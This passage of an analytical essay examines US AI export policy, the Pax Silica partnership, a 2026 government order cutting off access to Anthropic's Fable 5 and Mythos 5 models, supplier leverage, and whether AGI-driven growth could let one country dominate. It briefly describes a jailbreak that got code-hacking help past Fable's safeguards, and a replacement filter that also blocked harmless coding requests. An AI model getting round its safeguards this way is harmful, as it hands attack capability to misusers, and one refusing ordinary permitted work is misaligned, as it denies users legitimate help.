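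The Department of Commerce presumes that a package meets its test for American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value is American. Americans normally have to own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. A foreign company can lead on hardware or supply the models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country. The rules exclude companies from "countries of concern" as members or partners, and bar open-weight models developed by such companies, including Chinese ones.

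Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. Stan (2026) writes in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the chosen groups get priority help from American officials, faster review of export licences, and priority referrals for government financing.

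All of those benefits go to the sellers. A foreign buyer may get a faster delivery or a cheaper loan, but the program gives it no right to keep receiving the service, and even the sellers have no guarantee of an export licence. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the government could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If so, buyers are gaining from American companies, and the program gives them little added reason to be grateful to Washington.

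The 51 percent rules resemble the Navigation Acts, English laws that from 1651 reserved much of the country's trade for English ships. The 1660 version required three-quarters of a ship's crew to be English. These laws helped cause the Dutch wars, and Britain didn't repeal most of them until 1849, so the open trading order that people associate with British sea power came late. The American rules belong to the older, more protectionist kind of maritime policy, though they are much milder, because they determine which packages diplomats will promote and don't stop Brazil from buying a Chinese model.

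The second scheme, Pax Silica, is an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The declaration, attached to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), contains few enforceable promises. Signatories support cooperation in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices such as dumping (selling abroad at artificially low prices). The declaration doesn't name China, its obvious target.

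In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. "Endeavor" commits them only to try, and the European Union's experience suggests that the United States chose the word deliberately. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that the EU received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Its negotiator had first asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal promise of it.

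Members get some practical help. In August 2026 the State Department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). By August, 35 countries had also signed a separate statement on AI policy, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. With this statement the United States is asking for influence over other countries' laws, which is more than a merchant normally wants from a customer. But it is much less than the dictation Vattel feared, since countries sign voluntarily and can presumably ignore the statement later.

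The State Department calls Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" and says it does not aim to isolate anyone (The Tribune, *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). Others see a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, meaning positions from which they can cut others off, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes in an analysis of what India could expect from joining. Both descriptions can be true, because a club can be very good for its members and still be useful against outsiders.

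### An open sea and an owned service

In 1609 the Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius argued that nobody could own the sea, because nobody could occupy it and one ship's passage left it just as good for the next. He was defending the Dutch East India Company's right to trade where Portugal claimed a monopoly. Britain closed parts of the sea in wartime, which the armed neutrals resented, but in peacetime a French captain could sail to Brazil without the Royal Navy's permission.

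Neither of Grotius's reasons applies to a closed AI model. The owner controls the computers that hold the model, and each request uses chips that cannot serve anyone else at the same moment. According to Eastmoney's brief, about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, so a customer may need the continued consent of two American companies as well as the US government.

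Buying the hardware is also subject to permission. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The same month, a new American rule began to require a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the chips might be diverted (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Singapore without the licence that a Singaporean competitor needs.

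Singapore was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, a declaration about access for trusted partners. Less than a year after it signed, its companies needed a new licence. The American worry about smuggling may well be reasonable, but no comparable rule applied to a friendly country's ships on the open sea in peacetime.

Trade by sea also taught people how to do it. German and American shipowners of the nineteenth century used routes that the Royal Navy patrolled, and they came away with ships, experienced crews and capital, all of which could help build a rival merchant fleet. A company that rents a frontier model gets finished work and learns how to use AI, but it learns much less about how to make one. (It can train a weaker model on the stronger one's answers, which is one reason sellers watch for customers who do this.)

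Open-weight models are AI's closest equivalent to an open sea, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. In its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Reiners thinks Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible to Europeans, because they are cheap and don't depend on American permission. Being a year behind is a nuisance for most office work, but it could be disastrous for a bank whose attackers have this year's model. Much of AI is therefore open, but not the capabilities that matter most in a conflict.

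AI companies also differ from navies in that they both sell a service and control the model that could help protect its users. The Royal Navy protected trade, while British merchants competed with foreign ones for cargoes. A Dutch merchant who thought a London trading house charged too much could go elsewhere and still sail safely. By combining the two roles, AI companies seem closer to the East India Company, although they have no armies. A customer who leaves an AI company keeps any fixes its model has already helped make, but can no longer use the model to find new flaws.

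A seller needs its customers' money, which should make it less likely than a navy to coerce them. Reiners argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it would have less self-destructive ways than ordering some of its most profitable companies to stop serving them. Anthropic isn't among the most profitable, with an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that loss and its $895.4 billion in commitments give it even more reason to keep its foreign customers. This need for income restrains the company much more than the government. A shutdown would cost Anthropic revenue from those customers, while the officials with the power to order one would face some lost tax receipts and angry complaints.

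## Can an AI supplier coerce its customers by cutting them off?

On 12 June 2026 American officials ordered a shutdown affecting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required the company from then on to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff.

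Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

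### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly against particular Chinese buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but this one covered every foreigner.

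Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground explains very well why someone like a Canadian accountant should lose access.

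It's also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export, since the model never leaves Anthropic's computers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

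Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government's best reply is probably that customers can train a rival model on Fable's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because, under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not an export, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

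Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. It complained that each day without Fable "erodes the company's ability to survive" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*). Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on whether the government may issue such an order again.

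### Why the models went off, and how they came back

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He wrote that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also said other departments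 had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model could write the single demonstration attack that Fable had written. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

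Anthropic and the American government were also already in a dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the only reason for the restriction.

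Anthropic's version is better documented than the government's. Anthropic named the models it tested, so a rival or a government laboratory could have contradicted it, whereas the government published no technical evidence. The officials may still have been sincere, since people who have just learned of one way past a safeguard may reasonably worry that there are others.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

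By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised to give the government early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

Neither side's account involves a demand on a foreign country such as France or Japan, and no foreign customer could have regained access to Fable by conceding something. Washington's order put pressure on Anthropic. For customers abroad, the cut-off was closer to an accident, though they learned from it how quickly a deliberate one could happen.

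### Cutting off and watching

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power weaponized interdependence. Many global networks have a few hubs that nearly everyone has to use. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access to it (what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect).

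One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian organization that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and heavy American pressure.

Sea powers also cut rivals off and spied on them. Within hours of entering the First World War, Britain cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph cables. German diplomats then had to use routes that British codebreakers could tap, and in 1917 the codebreakers read a telegram that helped bring the United States into the war.

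*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the data centres that serve them. It treats the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. Surveillance through the hub has attracted less attention, although Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A bank's prompts may contain the source code of its payment system, and a trade ministry's may contain its negotiating position. Prompts can be more revealing than payment records because they can show what someone is planning, not just that money moved. There is no public evidence that American officials have read allied governments' prompts, but American law gives them several ways to demand data that American companies store.

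Cutting customers off conflicts with watching them, because officials can watch only those who keep using the service. A government that learns a lot from the traffic therefore has a reason to leave the connection open. It also has a reason to keep quiet about what it learns, which makes it hard for other countries to organize against the surveillance.

### A blockade without ships

An AI cutoff can take effect much faster than a naval blockade, the obvious historical comparison. Anthropic's customers lost Fable in an evening, whereas Germany's worst hunger came in the winter of 1916–17, more than two years after Britain began restricting its sea trade in August 1914.

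A cut-off is also easier to undo than a blockade. Anthropic restored Fable the day after Lutnick withdrew his order, whereas a blockaded country needs months to refill its warehouses and win back its customers. This makes a cut-off less cruel but easier to order, because officials need less certainty when they can reverse the decision the next day, and they can also repeat it.

Blockaded countries lived on their stocks, and most members of the International Energy Agency still have to hold oil equal to 90 days of net imports in case supplies are cut off. Customers who rent an AI model can't stockpile its future answers, because they can't predict everything they will need to ask. They can keep the work the model has already done, and they can store an open-weight model, which isn't used up like grain but does go out of date. They also need hardware to run the stored model. Moonshot, the Chinese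 developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to hold the hardware along with the weights.

The law restricts a cut-off much less than a blockade. A blockade is an act of war, and under the traditional rules a government had to announce it publicly and enforce it against the ships of all nations alike. Stopping its own companies from selling is not an act of war, and trade agreements usually make broad exceptions for national security. Lutnick needed only a private letter to one company. The victims of a cut-off would therefore have trouble persuading others that they had been attacked.

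The June order was an embargo, which made it milder than a blockade in one important respect. The United States stopped only its own company's sales, while a blockading navy also stops third parties from supplying the target. Anthropic's customers could buy from another supplier the same evening, and the damage from an embargo depends mostly on how good the alternatives are.

### A measure of leverage

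The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar point in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over smaller countries in south-eastern Europe. Hirschman argued that the power to interrupt trade depends on how much the other country gains from it and how hard the other country would find it to replace. A simple measure in that spirit is:

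leverage = value of the leader's service − value of the best alternative + cost of switching

Suppose the Portuguese insurer gains €10 million a year from the leader's models, after paying for them. The best alternative would bring it €8 million, and moving its systems there would cost €1 million. Over the first year, the leader's leverage is 10 − 8 + 1 = €3 million. The insurer would rather accept a demand that costs it up to €3 million than lose the service.

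| Situation | Leader's service | Best alternative | Switching | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Open-weight models fall behind | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Open-weight models catch up | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| They catch up and the insurer has rehearsed the move | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the alternative drops from 8 to 5, leverage doubles, even though the leader's service hasn't improved. The insurer can also become more exposed when both services improve. If the leader's service rises to 20 and the alternative to 14, leverage is 7, even though the alternative is far better than it was at the start.

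Whether the insurer does better to switch or wait also depends on how long the cut-off lasts. With no AI at all, it loses €10 million a year, or about €0.5 million over 18 days, which is less than the cost of switching. At the starting figures, waiting is better if the cut-off ends within about six and a half weeks. But on 12 June nobody outside the government knew how long the order would last, and most officials probably didn't either.

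Real alternatives are better for some tasks than for others. Woodward and Rogoyski report tests of Kimi K3 that British and American government evaluators published in July 2026. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In a second test on 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap. A supplier's leverage over an insurer that wants letters drafted may therefore be close to the switching cost, while its leverage over a bank that wants its own software tested is more like the second row of the table.

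The figures also depend on who cuts the customer off. If a single company does it, the customer can switch to a competitor, perhaps one worth 9.5. But the American government can order every American developer to stop serving a customer at once, which leaves that customer with an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one. So Anthropic alone has little leverage over anyone who can buy from OpenAI, and the government holds most of the American AI industry's coercive power.

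The June cut-off was a weak test of how much a cut-off can hurt, because Fable 5 had been public for just over three days, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. Woodward and Rogoyski write that some businesses stopped in the middle of tasks, which is believable, but few can have come to depend on a product that new. The order showed that the government could act fast. Nobody has experienced a long cut-off from all American models, which would be far worse.

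The open-weight fallback has political risks. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell closed models, argued the opposite in Washington that week. China could also stop publishing its best models. If the insurer could get only an old open-weight model and its best alternative fell to 3, leverage would rise to 8. A downloaded copy would still run, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to keep their own copies instead of relying on a download site. Similarly, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

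### What a cut-off costs the seller

Suppose the seller makes a profit of €1 million a year from the insurer and has nine other customers like it. Cutting off the insurer would cost the seller that €1 million, or €5 million if four of the other customers got scared and left too. The threat makes sense only if the seller's side wants something that is worth more than €5 million to it and that the insurer can give up for less than €3 million.

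A government might drop a Chinese supplier or vote a certain way in an international body to avoid being cut off from an AI supplier. But if it has a reasonable alternative, it won't give up a province or its independence to avoid the cut-off. The threat therefore works better for frequent small demands than for rare enormous ones. This is closer to the commercial bullying that European states put up with from sea powers than to anything Napoleon did.

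There is little evidence so far on how many customers a cutoff scares away. A commentary from the think tank CEPA claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic sources". Anthropic's revenue still grew in the quarter after the shutdown, though more slowly, so there was no mass departure. But customers who decided in June to leave may need a year or two to do it.

### Controls since June

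The shutdown hurt Americans as much as foreigners, which gave the government a strong reason to end it quickly. Since then officials have moved towards choosing who gets a new model. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

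An executive order of 2 June had set up this process as voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of President Trump, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and Kessler's remark makes that hard to dispute. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

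A cut-off does less harm to the country imposing it if that country can choose whom to exclude. If officials keep a list of who may buy, they can leave one country off it while sales to the rest continue, so no American company has to stop work. The Center for American Progress worries mainly about favouritism at home, but foreign governments have at least as much reason to care who writes the list.

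The November 2026 rule that made Singaporean companies apply for chip licences also covers remote computing. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

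The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type first sold in 2022. Woodward and Rogoyski put a normal cluster for frontier work at 100,000 chips, so the rule also covers far smaller operations. The rule applies anywhere in the world, to chips already exported as well as new ones. Linked data centres count as one.

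This is much closer to a blockade than the June order was. The United States is telling a Malaysian data centre which customers it may serve, and that kind of interference with third parties provoked the armed neutrality leagues. The Malaysian firm has a weaker complaint than the neutral captains had, because they were sailing their own ships and it bought American chips, but that difference may not reassure its government.

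The rule may also increase American leverage over countries other than China. If Chinese developers train their models more slowly because they can't rent enough chips, the best open-weight models will fall further behind, and the insurer in Lisbon will have a worse alternative. This effect isn't part of the rule's stated purpose, and it would happen even if no one in Washington wanted it.

### Is the fear justified?

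Woodward and Rogoyski think dependence on foreign frontier models is becoming a national security problem. Access can be revoked, and attackers can still use open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts, so a country might lose its best defensive tools while its enemies keep good offensive ones. They admit that the danger lies mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still result from basic security failings. They also acknowledge that what happened in June may have been an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works.

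The best historical evidence that customers will hedge against a cut-off comes from satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived one and China built another. The three together cost tens of billions of dollars. Allies paid heavily for protection against a cut-off that never came, so a government's good record may not stop customers from hedging.

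Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown. He describes the June order as a hurried response to an alleged jailbreak, in which officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He also argues that Washington recognizes the harm in driving customers away. In 2025, he points out, it relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because strict limits would have given the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

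Reiners is probably right about the motive in June, and the facts support him. But a hospital that loses its service through a hurried mistake is no better off than one that loses it through malice, so much of Woodward and Rogoyski's case still holds even if he is right. He also acknowledges that American controls on frontier models have tightened since June.

The harm a supplier does to itself by cutting off a customer is a stronger deterrent when the customer is large. Cutting off the European Union would cost American AI companies a great deal of revenue. Cutting off Denmark, with about 6 million people, would cost them very little directly, and the main restraint would be the alarm it caused elsewhere. A small country therefore can't rely on its custom for protection as much as a large market can, and needs a good alternative or friends who would treat its cut-off as their own problem.

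### When a whole economy runs on the service

Levy and Thompson concede that a dominant sea power is a greater threat among states that live by trade. In 1806 Britain went to war with Prussia and seized hundreds of its merchant ships. Prussia lived mainly off its land, and within months it had set the quarrel aside to fight Napoleon, whose army was the real danger. The Dutch, who lived by trade, could not do the same when they went to war with England in 1652. English ships captured more than a thousand of their merchant vessels in about two years. The concession applies to AI too, where the threat depends on how large the numbers in the leverage formula are.

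Suppose a country would lose 30 percent of what it gains from AI in a cut-off, as the insurer does at the starting point. If AI adds 1 percent to national income, the loss is 0.3 percent of national income, which would hurt some companies and concern the trade minister. If AI comes to account for 30 percent of national income, the loss is 9 percent, about as much as Britain's economy shrank in 2020, during the pandemic. A leader that could do this to another great power by sending a letter would be a danger to that country's government as well as its companies, even if the leader had only ever wanted customers.

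Dependence on that scale would also let the supplier make larger demands. A government facing a 9 percent loss might change its foreign policy, its laws or its choice of allies, which would be dictation in Vattel's sense. Good open-weight models could keep the loss much smaller, and so could a counter-threat. The Netherlands can withhold chipmaking machines and China can withhold minerals, just as the English and the Dutch could each sink the other's ships. A country that depends on the leader's AI and supplies nothing the leader needs would be in the position of Awadh, which kept its ruler but could not do without its protector.

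## Can a country dominate by growth and trade alone?

Awadh came to depend on a company with an army, but a country could also come to depend on a leading country that never threatened anyone and grew much faster than the rest. Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Davidson starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in a 2014 book, and it usually brings to mind a military or technological breakthrough. Davidson asks whether economic growth could produce the same result without aggression. Such a country would look like a sea power for nearly all of its rise, because it would trade with everyone without seizing territory. Great powers that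 waited for it to threaten someone's territory might find their combined economies too small to stop it.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history, which means by a similar percentage each year. If every country grows at the same rate, each keeps its share of world output. American output, for example, is about eight times British output. If both economies grow at 2.5 percent a year for a century, both become nearly twelve times larger and the ratio is still eight.

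Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, could change this once robots can do the physical work too. A country that earns more today can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would do more work and so produce more output to spend. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.)

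A simple equation describes this kind of growth. If Y is a country's output, t is time in years and a is a constant, then

dY/dt = aY²

The growth rate is the left side divided by Y, which comes to aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Starting from output Y₀, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

Suppose a is 0.1, the leader starts at 1 and the follower starts at 0.5. At first, the leader grows 10 percent a year and the follower 5 percent.

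| Year | Leader | Follower | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 14% |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 8% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |

The follower nearly doubles its output in ten years, which most governments would consider a success, but its share of total output falls from a third to a hundredth. Its government would get little warning, because after eight years it would still have a seventh of the total.

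This is an illustration, not a forecast. The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 10, so real growth would have to fall below it before then, probably because the leader ran short of energy, materials or places to build.

### More than half the world

The example leaves out trade. Suppose three followers, each of size 0.5, share markets and technology so fully that they grow as one economy of 1.5. That economy starts out growing at 15 percent a year, faster than the leader. After 6.6 years it reaches 150, while the leader reaches 2.9, or 2 percent of the total.

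Davidson therefore concludes that a country has to produce more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow the rest. Below that share, the other countries can trade among themselves and outgrow it. Such a trading bloc could serve the same purpose as a balancing coalition without any military alliance.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. A quarter can't grow eightfold, so the eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of a country's output to everyone else's. For the United States that ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73 percent of the total. But Britain never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output, on the usual estimates, so we can't learn from its history how other great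 powers would treat a trading state that produced more than half.

A bloc could dominate sooner than a single country, since the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output. Davidson raises an objection. If 100 people control equal parts of the economy, any 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited into the first bloc has reason to worry about being left out of the second. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together. That is possible, but the American order of June 2026 cut off the citizens of democratic allies along with everyone else.

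No country is self-sufficient, and a leader that stopped trading would have to recreate whatever it used to import. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had produced over half of the world's output would still produce over half, and it would soon make up the loss if its economy was doubling every year.

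This depends on the damage being equal. Suppose the leader has 55 percent of world output, and a break in trade cuts its output to a third of what it was but cuts the rest of the world's only to half. The leader's share drops to 45 percent, and the others can then outgrow it. Losing access to Dutch chipmaking machines could easily hurt a country more than losing access to a chatbot.

### Why a good trade can be alarming

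In the table, the follower makes an absolute gain because it ends up richer than it started, but a relative loss because the leader gains much more. The European Union has experienced a mild version of this. Its share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025, according to the White House, although Europeans became considerably richer over those years.

A single trade can make the follower richer and still shrink its share of total output in the long run. Suppose the leader and the follower make a deal at the start that immediately adds 0.1 to the output of each. The follower's output rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and its share rises from 33 to 35 percent. But growth speeds up with size, so the deal also brings the leader's takeoff forward by almost a year. By year 9 the follower's output is 1.3, over 40 percent more than the 0.91 it would have had without the deal. The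 leader's output is 110 instead of 10, so the follower's share is 1 percent instead of 8.

Whether the follower should mind depends on what the leader can do with 110. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in a passage the Open University quotes, wrote that states will pass up even large mutual gains "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Other scholars thought states mostly care about their own gains and can therefore cooperate quite well. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) connects this disagreement to the use of force. In its model, a state worries about a rival's relative gains when the rival could benefit from using them against it in a war. When the losses from fighting would outweigh the benefits, the same state can accept a deal that favours the other side.

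This fits the way Europe treated sea powers. Most continental governments let British merchants get rich because Britain couldn't easily turn that wealth into an army in Vienna. The exception, France's war against the Dutch in 1672, also fits. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, believed that about 20,000 ships carried all of Europe's trade, that the Dutch owned at least 15,000 of them, and that France could get more only if the Dutch had fewer. His tariffs against Dutch goods helped bring on the war. Unlike Britain, the Dutch Republic was also a neighbour with a long land frontier.

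The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that the distinction between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals, because the division of a good is always relative. That is true of a disputed valley, where every acre one side gets is lost to the other, but less true of AI services, where both sides can end up with more. Influence is closer to the valley, because two countries can both get richer, but when one gains influence over the other's decisions in a negotiation, the other has to give way somewhere.

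Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two rivals but matters much less when there are more than two. When many countries buy the leader's AI, one that refuses falls behind its neighbours as well as the leader. Suppose ten countries each gain 1 from buying and the leader gains 3 from each of them. A country that refuses loses its whole gain but reduces the leader's total gain by only a tenth. Each country would therefore buy, even though all ten might prefer that none did.

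### Diffusion

Past technological leads have eroded mainly through diffusion, the spread of a technology to people who did not invent it. Britain tried to prevent this by forbidding skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater left for America, having memorized the workings of a cotton-spinning machine, and he was soon running a mill in Rhode Island.

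AI is hard to keep secret too. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing time to answer. Davidson believes the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon released one. Customers can also train their own models on a rival model's answers and take apart any robot they buy.

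In the growth example, perfect diffusion would let the follower use every improvement immediately, so it would grow at the leader's rate and keep its third of the total. But as growth speeds up, the same delay reduces the follower's share more. Suppose the follower always grows at the rate the leader had a year earlier. By year 9.9 it is ten times its original size, but its share has fallen to about 5 percent. If the delay is five weeks, it keeps about 20 percent.

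Copying therefore has to speed up along with invention. It might, if the follower has good AI of its own to do the copying. Engineers who took apart a foreign robot at ordinary human speed would finish after it was obsolete. How much diffusion slows a leader down depends a lot on whether other countries' AI is a few weeks or a few years behind, which is one more reason open-weight models matter.

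Davidson gives another reason to expect diffusion, even without copying. AGI would supply a huge amount of thinking, but putting it to use would take factories, machines, raw materials and people to handle them, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI system might therefore teach workers in a German factory to build robots. The robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them and they could help build the next generation. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German owners might keep most of the profit, but a monopoly could charge them much more.

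Washington could forbid these sales, but that would lower American output and might lose the customers to China. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies extending today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. In another, a small group seizes power in the United States and wants dominance for its own sake. He holds all these views tentatively and says he doesn't know how strong diffusion will be after AGI.

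The peaceful route is therefore much less like sea power than it first appears. A leader that sells freely spreads its technology and probably stays below the point at which it could outgrow everyone. To stop that spread, it would have to refuse profitable sales, guard its machines and shut friendly countries out of markets. Other states would then lose the shared gains that made a dominant navy tolerable, and the leagues of armed neutrality formed over a smaller grievance. Other countries would also see these restrictions years before they saw the leader's share pass 90 percent. The danger arises if the technology spreads slowly even without restrictions, because the leader can then keep trading with everyone while its lead grows.

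### When a lead feeds itself

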